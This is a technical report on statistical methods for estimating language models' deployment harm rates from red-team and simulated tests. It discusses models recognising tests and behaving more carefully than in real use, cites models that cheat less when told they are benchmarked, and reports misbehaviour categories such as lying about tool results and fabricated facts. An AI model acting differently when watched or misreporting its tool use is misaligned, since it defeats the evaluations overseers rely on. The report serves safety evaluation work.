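A sensitivity analysis is more realistic than an adjustment in most small tests. Let θ be users' success rate divided by red-teamers' success rate on prompts with the same recorded inputs. If θ is 0.5 on both topics, the deployment rate falls from 2.36% to 1.18%. If θ is 0.5 on B only, the rate falls to 1.38%. A θ of 0.42 on both topics would lower the estimate to 1%, so an evaluator who reports a higher rate should be ready to defend a higher θ.

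Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the invented data ran from 0.8% to 6.9%, and allowing θ to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 extends the lower end to 0.4%. For some harms, θ could also exceed 1, because a distressed user in a long conversation may draw out a dangerous answer that a paid attacker might not think to look for.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may detect signs of a test, such as a stock jailbreak phrase or an implausible scenario, and respond more carefully than it would to a user. The covariate shift assumption then fails even if X is the full text of the prompt, because the system prompt, the tools or the rest of the conversation may reveal the test. No weighting of the prompts can correct this, because the labels come from the model's more careful behaviour during testing.

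Suppose the model recognises a share g of the test prompts, and recognition multiplies the chance of harm by k. If it never suspects a test in deployment, and recognises risky and safe prompts equally often, then

measured rate = deployment rate × [1 − g(1 − k)]

The table shows the deployment rates that would produce the measured 2.36%.

| Effect of recognition on harm | g = 20% | g = 50% | g = 80% |
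|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents it (k = 0) | 2.95% | 4.72% | 11.80% |
| Halves it (k = 0.5) | 2.62% | 3.15% | 3.93% |
| Doubles it (k = 2) | 1.97% | 1.57% | 1.31% |

The last row is possible because a model might comply more readily if it concludes that nobody will act on its answer. Evaluators can measure g to some extent, but k is harder to measure. They can't get k by comparing the harm rate on prompts that the model called a test with the rate on the rest, because a crude attack may be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse.

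A better diagnostic is to send the same prompt in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare the paired labels. This check has very little power when harms are rare. If recognition halved the harm rate on topic B, 200 paired prompts would produce about four harmful responses in one setting and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prompts on topic A would give a clearer answer, but applying it to topic B would require assuming that k is the same on both topics.

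The corrections for users and for test recognition multiply if they are independent. If users succeed half as often as red-teamers, and the model recognises half the test prompts and never responds harmfully to those, the two errors cancel and 2.36% is correct. If users succeed as often as red-teamers, the same level of recognition makes the deployment rate 4.72%, even though the red-team labels would be identical.

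## Intervals for rare harms

In the invented example, four harmful responses on topic B supply 83% of the 2.36% estimate. A normal interval works poorly here because those four responses determine both the estimate and its standard error. If chance had produced only one harmful response on topic B, with every attacker still getting four harmful responses on topic A, the estimate would be 0.89% with a standard error of 0.48 points. The 95% interval would then end at 1.8%, below the true rate. With no harmful responses on topic B, the standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to the single value 0.4%.

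If the true B rate is 2%, a test of this size will produce at most one harmful B response 9% of the time when responses are independent, and about 17% of the time when ρ is 0.2. A sound 95% interval should fall entirely below the true rate only about 2.5% of the time.

*Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, by Ashley, Lee and Barden of the US Government Accountability Office, quotes a rule of thumb from the textbook author William Cochran. An interval based on the normal distribution needs about 60 positive results when the rate is 10%, 70 when it is 5%, and 80 when it is very low. The invented data have about three positive results after allowing for weights and clusters.

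### Exact intervals on an effective sample size

For independent yes/no results, the Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the highest rate at which a test of that size would still have a 2.5% chance of finding so few harms, and its lower limit is the reverse. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted this to survey data by replacing the sample size with

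effective size = [R̂(1 − R̂) / variance] × (t for n − 1 degrees of freedom / t for d degrees of freedom)²

The first factor is the usual effective sample size. The second is a t adjustment like Anglin's, where d is the number of clusters minus the number of strata from which the evaluator drew them. The evaluator multiplies the effective size by R̂ to get the effective number of harms, then puts both numbers into the binomial formula.

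In the invented data, the standard error of 1.34 points gives an effective sample size of about 127 and 3.0 effective harms, so the exact interval is 0.5% to 6.7%. Applying the t factor (d = 39) reduces the effective sample size to 120 and the effective harms to 2.8, which widens the interval to 0.5% to 6.9%.

The method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, provided that the clusters are independent and the variance estimate is accurate. The variance is hard to estimate here. The standard error of 1.34 points assumes that ρ is 0.2, but estimating it from the cluster totals would give between 0.93 and 1.94 points, depending on how many attackers elicited the four harmful B responses. The upper limit, before the t factor is applied, would then range from 5.0% to 9.9%.

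Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) simulated 648 survey designs in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. When the data were clustered and the effective sample size came from a simple variance estimate, every interval they tried covered the true rate too rarely. They traced most of this problem to how the effective sample size was estimated. Calculating the variance from one ρ estimated for all the strata helped more than the t factor did, even though a single ρ oversimplifies. They preferred the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Their lowest true rate was 5% and their largest clusters had seven members, so these intervals could easily perform worse on red-team data.

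Unequal weights are another reason for caution. According to *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs*, Statistics New Zealand hesitated to use the method for a survey of problem gambling, which estimated rates of 1.3% and 0.5%. The survey's clusters were smaller and its weights more variable than those in Graubard and Korn's simulations. Target weights for red-team data are often more variable than the simulated ones too.

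Kaur objects to the method on principle, because the binomial formula assumes a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. Writing the formula with the beta distribution allows fractions, but the resulting "exact" interval is no longer guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

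### When the test finds no harm

The effective sample size is undefined when the sample contains no harms, because the estimated variance is zero. Graubard and Korn's method then uses the actual sample size, as if the responses were independent. They warned about this in a passage that Ashley and colleagues quote. Suppose that 10% of clusters are entirely positive and the rest entirely negative, and a survey takes all 100 members of each of ten clusters. The survey finds no positives 35% of the time, and the method then gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%. Ashley and colleagues found the same failure without clusters, in simulated audits that took half the sample from 5% of the transactions. A red team that concentrates on weapons prompts samples in a similar way.

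When a test finds no harms, its data contain no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to estimate ρ from other data. These can be earlier tests of the same kind, or the results on topic A if attackers' skill varies as much on topic B as on topic A.

A beta-binomial model puts ρ directly into the calculation. It gives each attacker a personal harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate p, and treats that attacker's responses as independent given the personal rate. The chance that an attacker gets no harms in n prompts is

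[1 − sp/s] × [1 − sp/(s + 1)] × … × [1 − sp/(s + n − 1)], with s = 1/ρ − 1

Raising this probability to the power of 40 gives the chance that the test finds no harms. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. The table shows the results of this and three other calculations for a test that finds no harms in the 200 prompts from topic B. The last column adds the 0.4 points from topic A.

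| Treatment of the 40 attackers | Upper limit on topic B | Upper limit on the deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 responses independent | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.2 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Effective size of 111 (design effect 1.8) | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Each attacker counts once | 7.2% | 7.5% |

The beta-binomial limit is lower than the one from the design effect because the design effect describes a variance, not the chance of finding no harm. The choice of a beta distribution matters little. If each attacker has one fixed chance of harm on every B prompt and ρ is 0.2, the limit lies between 1.8% and 2.2% for any distribution of skill. The limit is highest when some attackers have a moderate chance of harm and the rest have none.

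If we count each attacker as one trial, we don't need a value for ρ. When none of 40 attackers succeeds, the upper limit on the share of attackers who would get at least one harmful response in five tries is 7.2%. (The "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 7.5%.) The rate per response cannot exceed that share. The per-attacker limit is the right one for adaptive attackers, whose whole campaign Kaur treats as one trial.

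Unequal weights raise the limit too. If all 1,000 responses had been harmless, the rule of three would give 0.3% over the test distribution. Over the deployment distribution, the harm could be concentrated in the topic that the test covered most thinly, and the limit becomes

3 × (largest target weight) / (number of responses)

which is 3 × 4.9 / 1,000, or about 1.5%. Clustering would raise it further.

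### Bayesian models with several strata

A Bayesian model starts from a prior distribution for the unknown rates and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues used a beta-binomial model with a uniform prior on the overall rate and a prior on d, which measures how similar the clusters are and determines ρ through ρ = 1/(1 + d). Their prior on d gives ρ a median of 0.59 and a less than 2% chance of being below 0.2. That may suit reading tests, where questions about one passage are highly correlated, but a red-team test with only four harmful responses would leave the estimate of ρ close to the prior. An evaluator should centre the prior for ρ on values from comparable red-team tests.

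With target weights, the model must estimate a rate for each stratum. The mixed model described earlier, with a baseline for each topic and a skill level for each attacker, becomes a hierarchical Bayesian model once its parameters have priors. Fitting it produces thousands of plausible sets of parameter values. The evaluator calculates the deployment rate from each set, averaging over attackers and topics as before, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The model assumes that attackers are independent draws from one population and that their skill follows the chosen distribution.

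A rough version needs no special software. Dividing the B counts by the design effect of 1.8 leaves 2.2 harmful and 108.9 harmless responses. A uniform prior adds one response of each kind, and combining the result with the 20% rate on A gives a deployment interval of 1.0% to 6.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half a response of each kind and gives 0.8% to 6.2%.

The prior matters far more when there are many small strata. For example, if 50 equally common topics each have 20 independent prompts and none of the 1,000 responses is harmful, a separate uniform prior for each topic gives every topic an expected harm rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. Averaging over topics keeps that mean but narrows the uncertainty, so the 95% interval for the deployment rate is roughly 3.4% to 5.8%. The rule of three, applied to all 1,000 responses, puts the upper limit at only 0.3%. A hierarchical model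 avoids this problem by estimating the distribution of topic rates from all 50 topics together. But its estimate for a topic with few prompts depends on the other topics, which is risky if that topic is unusual.

### What a clean test can show

Kaur measures how far a clean test should change a developer's opinion, which an upper limit does not measure. The method compares two hypotheses, that the model has a certain harm rate and that it has half that rate. A clean test should shift the odds between them by a factor equal to the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses.

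Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. A clean test, meaning one with no harms, favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A model with a 1% rate would pass by luck 0.5% of the time, and one with a 0.1% rate would pass 59% of the time. A test with one harm would still favour 0.5% over 1%, but by a factor of about 7, because about five harms would be expected at a 1% rate.

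These figures assume nearly independent trials. Suppose instead that the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten variants each, and that ρ is 0.1.

| | Independent | Beta-binomial | Effective size of 274 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean test if the rate is 1% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Factor favouring 0.5% over 1% | 13.7 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Chance of a clean test if the rate is 0.1% | 59% | 69% | 76% |
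| Factor favouring 0.05% over 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 95% upper limit | 0.57% | 0.82% | 1.1% |

Measured by the factor, even this mild correlation removes more than half the evidence at the 1% rate. At the 0.1% rate, there was little evidence even before accounting for correlation.

Kaur also calculates how much evidence a decision needs. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence that favours safety by a factor of 100. That takes 915 independent clean prompts for a 1% rate, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. With the design effect of 1.9 from the example above, the number for a 0.1% rate rises to about 17,500.

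Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial. If a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. To know those percentages, the evaluator has to run the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe and one known to be safe. The result also doesn't directly measure the deployment harm rate, because the percentages describe campaigns and not users' prompts.

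### Very small probabilities for a single prompt

An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also use the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). It estimates the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful response, even when ordinary sampling would almost never produce one. In that paper's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely response was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples.

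Their method is importance sampling, which has the same algebra as target weights but applies it to responses. They first make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals. They sample responses x from this version and compute

estimated probability = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × (1 if x is harmful, otherwise 0)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to the response. Harmful responses are now common in the sample, and the ratio scales each one down to its frequency in the original model.

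When the two models differ greatly, a few ratios become enormous and the estimate becomes unstable. To limit this, the researchers mix the two models' predictions for each word and switch to the original model after the first part of the response. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out prompts for which brute force found no harm, so the smallest estimates remain unchecked.

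In a later, less favourable test, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. The average estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and 129% for illegal goods. However, the model versions meant to be unsafe gave few harmful responses. For disinformation, the rate was 2.3%, compared with 2.6% for the original model. The errors may therefore reflect poor settings more than a flaw in the method, but they also show that it needs careful tuning.

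Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through generating the responses, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. The samples also remain usable if the evaluator later broadens the definition of harm. In a test on toxic stories with a much broader definition, the importance-sampling estimate was off by 58%, while most versions of the new method were within about 2%.

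Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that activation steering needs examples of the harm, which are hard to get when the harm is rare. They instead train the unsafe model using a score that rises as a response approaches the event. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the small model GPT-2, 95% of their estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The researchers could verify these probabilities independently, unlike the probability that a long answer would be judged harmful.

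None of these methods corrects for the judge's false positives, which can account for most of the estimated harm rate when real harm is rare. Brute-force sampling with the same judge has the same error, so agreement with its results does not rule the error out.

### What rewrites do to a cluster

The rewrites mentioned earlier, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much wording can change the risk. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm probability was about 1 in 8 million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 28% for the most dangerous of 25 rewrites. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, without jailbreaks. Taking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but users will also word the same request in many ways.

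This weakens the usual reason for expecting paraphrases to be redundant. Suppose that every seed has 25 wordings, of which one has a 25% chance of harm and the others have none. Every seed then has the same average rate, 1%, so labels from two randomly chosen wordings of a seed are almost uncorrelated. But two responses to the same wording have a correlation of 0.24. Ten responses to one wording would therefore give as much information as about three independent responses, compared with about ten for one response to each of ten wordings.

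The evaluator should still group results by seed when computing standard errors, because some requests are more dangerous than others in every wording and another test would use different seeds. But within a seed, new wordings provide more information than repeated samples of the same wording. Finding no harmful responses to the original wording is only weak evidence that the request is safe in other wordings.

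### From single prompts to deployment

*Estimating Tail Risks* uses the estimates for single prompts to predict the worst one that users will send. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of N new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^N

The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and accurately predicted the worst case in the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request had wordings in both parts. The result shows that the method can predict the worst case among new wordings of familiar requests. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all rewrites of each seed request in the same part. The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, which they aren't when users rephrase a refused request.

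The deployment harm rate is an average over prompts, so the evaluator would instead average the estimated probabilities using target weights. Importance sampling makes each probability more precise but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts. If 1 deployment prompt in 10,000 has a 50% chance of harm and all the others have a chance of 1 in a million, the harm rate is 0.0051%, and 98% of it comes from the rare prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts would miss all of them 90% of the time and give an estimate 51 times too low, even if every sampled prompt's probability were known exactly. The researchers tested mostly harmful requests and left a realistic sample of users' prompts to future work.

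### Spending the testing budget

More attackers always help, but recruiting one usually costs more than collecting another prompt from someone already hired. When all prompts are equally noisy, the number of prompts per attacker that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

√[(cost per attacker / cost per prompt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If recruiting an attacker costs $100, writing and labeling each prompt costs $4, and ρ = 0.2, the best number of prompts per attacker is √(25 × 4) = 10. The table compares ways to spend $4,800 on topic B.

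| Prompts per attacker | Attackers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 40 | 111 |
| 10 | 34 | 121 |
| 25 | 24 | 103 |
| 50 | 16 | 74 |

The choice matters little between 5 and 25. When ρ is uncertain, favoring more attackers makes sense because they also improve the variance estimate and lower the limit that counts each attacker once. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* makes the related point that smaller clusters in health surveys can partly make up for a smaller total sample. In automated tests, seeds take the place of attackers, and a new seed may require an expert's time, while a paraphrase takes almost no effort.

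The evaluator also has to divide prompts among strata. If results are independent and every prompt costs the same, the variance is lowest when the number of prompts in each stratum is proportional to Q × σ, where Q is the stratum's share of deployment and σ is the standard deviation of its labels. For example, an evaluator might have a budget of 10,000 for a deployment with three kinds of prompt.

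| Kind of prompt | Deployment share | Harm rate | Best share of the test | Target weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.01% | 74.7% | 1.30 |
| Sensitive | 2.9% | 1% | 22.2% | 0.13 |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 20% | 3.1% | 0.03 |

The test has about 31 times as many dangerous prompts as it would under proportional sampling from deployment, and the target weights correct for this. The overall rate is 0.059%, with a standard error of 0.013 percentage points, compared with 0.023 under proportional sampling. Proportional sampling would need about 32,000 prompts to reach the same standard error.

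The evaluator has to estimate the rates from a pilot before the test. If the pilot finds no harm in a stratum, the evaluator should not set that stratum's σ to zero, because the formula would then give it no prompts. It is safer to calculate σ from an upper limit for the rate. Where possible, each attacker should also write prompts in the same mixture of strata, for the reasons given earlier.

A test meant to show that harm is absent needs a different split. The zero-harm limit depends on the largest target weight, so it is lowest when the test matches deployment and every weight is 1. With 10,000 independent prompts, that limit is 0.030%, compared with 0.039% for the split in the table. The limit would be much higher for the invented red team, which has a weight of 4.9 on topic B.

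## Checking the estimate against deployment

Once the model is in use, the evaluator can draw a random sample of real responses, apply the same scoring rule and compare the result with the forecast. Both rates contain sampling error, so the standard error of the gap between them is

√[(standard error of the forecast)² + (standard error of the deployment sample)²]

Suppose 60 of 5,000 randomly drawn responses are harmful, a rate of 1.2% with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. The hypothetical red team's forecast of 2.36% was almost twice as high, but the gap of 1.16 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.35 points. The forecast is therefore consistent with the sample, though this is a weak test. If users succeed half as often as attackers, the expected deployment rate is 1.18%, and we could not tell from this sample whether the forecast was too high for that reason or because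 of an unlucky draw of 40 attackers.

Recording the topic of each sampled prompt makes the check more useful, because the evaluator can then split the error into two parts:

forecast − true rate = Σ (forecast share − true share) × forecast topic rate + Σ true share × (forecast topic rate − true topic rate)

The first sum is the error from a wrong target distribution. The second is the error from wrong harm rates within topics, which better topic shares would not fix.

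Nearly all the uncertainty in the example comes from the red-team data. Its 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 127, so labeling 127 randomly drawn deployment responses would give the same standard error, without requiring target weights or attackers who resemble users. Deployment responses don't exist before release, but the evaluator can approximate them by running the new model on prompts that users sent to the old one.

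### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader checks that response for each kind of misbehaviour, and the forecast is the share of responses it flags. In this report's notation, the old deployment supplies P, the evaluator hopes Q is close to it, and every target weight is 1. Because the researchers sample messages rather than people, the forecast is a rate per response.

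They tested the method on the roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations described earlier, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful or disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. The openings came from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, and the actual rates came from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March 2026.

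The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses the challenging prompts from OpenAI's system cards. Raw failure rates on those prompts are far higher than deployment rates. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, while the rate of harassment in deployment was 0.063%, about 330 times lower. For each category, the researchers therefore fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the challenging-prompt and deployment rates of three earlier models, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's challenging-prompt rate into a predicted deployment rate. A line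 fitted to only three points is an unreliable basis for a forecast. This correction also differs from target weighting, so the study doesn't show how well a reweighted red-team estimate would have done.

### How good the forecasts were

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses. The challenging prompts cover only disallowed content.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation | Challenging prompts | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
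|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulated rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the realised rates, while copying GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87.

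OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its simulation. For GPT-5.4, copying the old rates also gives a median error of about 1.5, and a worst error of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

In the registered test, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. The test scored each forecast by how improbable the actual count would be if the forecast were right, then averaged the scores over categories. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common kinds of misbehaviour have the most influence on this score. The simulation would have come out ahead if the test had excluded fabricated facts, but would have done much worse if it had excluded lying about tools.

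The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and in those 11 the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The forecasts registered before release had given p = 0.13, and the April ones p = 0.006, before the researchers corrected a mistake that had put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage. They made the correction after seeing the results, so they do not treat the final figure as confirmatory. The test also treats the categories as independent, although they share conversations and a simulator. A fault in the simulator could bias many forecasts in the same direction, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation's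 estimates were too low in 8 of the 11 content categories.

Forecasting the direction of change went better. For the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in disallowed content, forecasts from the simulation were right in 12 cases (92%) and those from the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 changes concern GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. Across all 27 changes, the simulation forecasts were right in 20 cases and the challenging-prompt forecasts in 16.

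The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five changes that only the simulation predicted correctly. Three are in extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts, so the method using those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. The other two are in violent wrongdoing. Because the five changes fall into only two categories, they are closer to two pieces of evidence than five.

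Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall may be easier than forecasting the rate itself, because the researchers predicted the direction by comparing two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new. If an unrealistic simulator multiplies both rates by the same factor, the error doesn't change which is higher.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues later ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on openings from its own deployment. Write S(old) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's openings and S(new) for its simulated rate on its own. Then

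forecast / realised rate = [S(old) / S(new)] × [S(new) / realised rate]

The first ratio measures the effect of the shift in openings, because both rates use the same model and simulator. The second measures how far the simulator differs from the real product, and the two errors can partly cancel.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulator, and with a perfect simulator the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulator's errors include the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Chance cannot explain that miss, because the forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 responses and the realised rate would have produced about 70. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software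 that serves users, which they have since fixed.

Tools are harder to simulate because their output depends on files and websites that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second language model imitated the tools. It could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool outputs and read-only network services. A judge that saw one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the second model lacked those aids. Even if a judge can't tell the two apart, their rates of misbehaviour could differ, but the rates for GPT-5.4 were also similar in real and simulated sessions.

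The limit of 2.5 applies to successive models in one product, so it is of little use for judging the much larger shift from a red team to users, or a model that can do new things. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. Users do not ask an old model for work it cannot do, so its logs will contain few situations where such failures could occur.

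The method also regenerates only one response, so it cannot show how the rest of the conversation would have changed with the new model. It is a poor way to find very rare harms, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky openings and correcting for the resulting bias, which would again require target weights.

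### Public conversations in place of logs

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's logs but can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last response in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

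Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the realised rate. Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. For six categories tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

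An outside evaluator also can't see the model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in the dishonesty categories from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

These forecasts used WildChat's own mixture of conversations. An outsider who knew the current share of each topic could weight the results to match, which might reduce the error for ordinary chat. Weighting would help little with the agentic categories, because WildChat has so few agentic conversations.

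### Did the model recognise the test?

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, whereas g is the share of tests it recognises while responding. Its written reasoning gives another indication. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of transcripts from Williams and colleagues' 15 tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). The last figure depends heavily on one test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. Weighting the 15 tests equally gives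 about 4.5%.

If the 5.1% and 5.4% figures are close to g in simulation and deployment, recognition hardly biases the simulated rate. Even if recognition prevented all harm wherever it occurred, the two rates would differ by only about 0.3% in relative terms.

For traditional tests, the effect on behaviour is harder to predict. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

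Other models may respond differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. If the added line captures the whole effect of recognition, k is about 0.2 for Fable 5.2 and 0.9 for Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, but it is a reason not to apply one model's correction for test recognition to another.

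### Users and weeks as clusters

The error bars on the simulated and realised rates are Bernoulli standard errors, √[r(1 − r)/N], which assume that all N responses are independent. Under the same assumption, 0.003% is the lowest rate that the search for new kinds of misbehaviour could reliably detect. Neither the paper nor its appendices report any adjustment for clustering by user or conversation. OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis, so nobody can group the responses by user unless some substitute code remains.

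Omitting the clustering adjustment probably matters little for users. Under Abadie and colleagues' sampling rule, responses drawn one at a time at random don't need it. As a rough check, suppose a heavy user sends 1,000 messages and the sample includes 1 message in 10,000. Each sampled message from that user would be accompanied by an average of 0.1 others from the same user, so even a correlation of 1 between them would raise the variance by only about 10%. This reasoning does not apply to a red team of 40 people.

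Change over time is a bigger concern, because a forecast covers a later period than its data. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt explain some of this. Bernoulli standard errors leave out variation between weeks. GPT-5.4's harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 has a Bernoulli standard error of about 3. If the true rate typically varied by 20% from week to week, that variation alone would give a two-week average a standard error of about 9. Two weeks are also too few to estimate how much the rate varies between weeks.

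WildChat needs more care because the test used about a tenth of its conversations, so someone with 1,000 conversations would contribute about 100, and because its users stand in for a wider population. However, the collection includes anonymised IP addresses, which Seegmiller and Preum used as proxies for users, so an outside evaluator can compute cluster-robust standard errors on WildChat. Nobody can do this on the stripped production data.

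To protect privacy while still grouping the data by account, a developer could replace each account identifier with a random code, calculate the cluster totals and then delete the codes. Only the standard error and the number of users would need to leave the secure system.

### What to report

Independent checks of production rates are still rare. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December 2026, to selected alignment evaluations, model reasoning, and transcripts from training and testing. The announced terms do not mention production traffic, though Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can request more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions. Most readers will have to judge a harm rate from the published report, which should include the following.

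| Item | What to state | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The unit, the population, the period and the estimate | 2.36% of responses to expected deployment prompts |
| Scoring rule | The rule's text, who or what applied it, and its error rates on deployment-like responses | One rule for all 1,000 responses |
| Clusters | What they are, how many there are, and their sizes | 40 attackers with 25 prompts each |
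| Source of Q | The data, dates and exclusions, and any inputs that the test lacks | Topic shares of 2% and 98% |
| Largest weights | Their size, and the share of the estimate that depends on them | 4.9 on topic B, which supplies 83% of the estimate |
| Effective sample size | The number, and whether it allows for both weights and clusters | About 127, allowing for both, if ρ is 0.2 |
| Interval | The method, its small-sample adjustment and the source of ρ | Wilson interval with a t adjustment, 0.8% to 6.9% |
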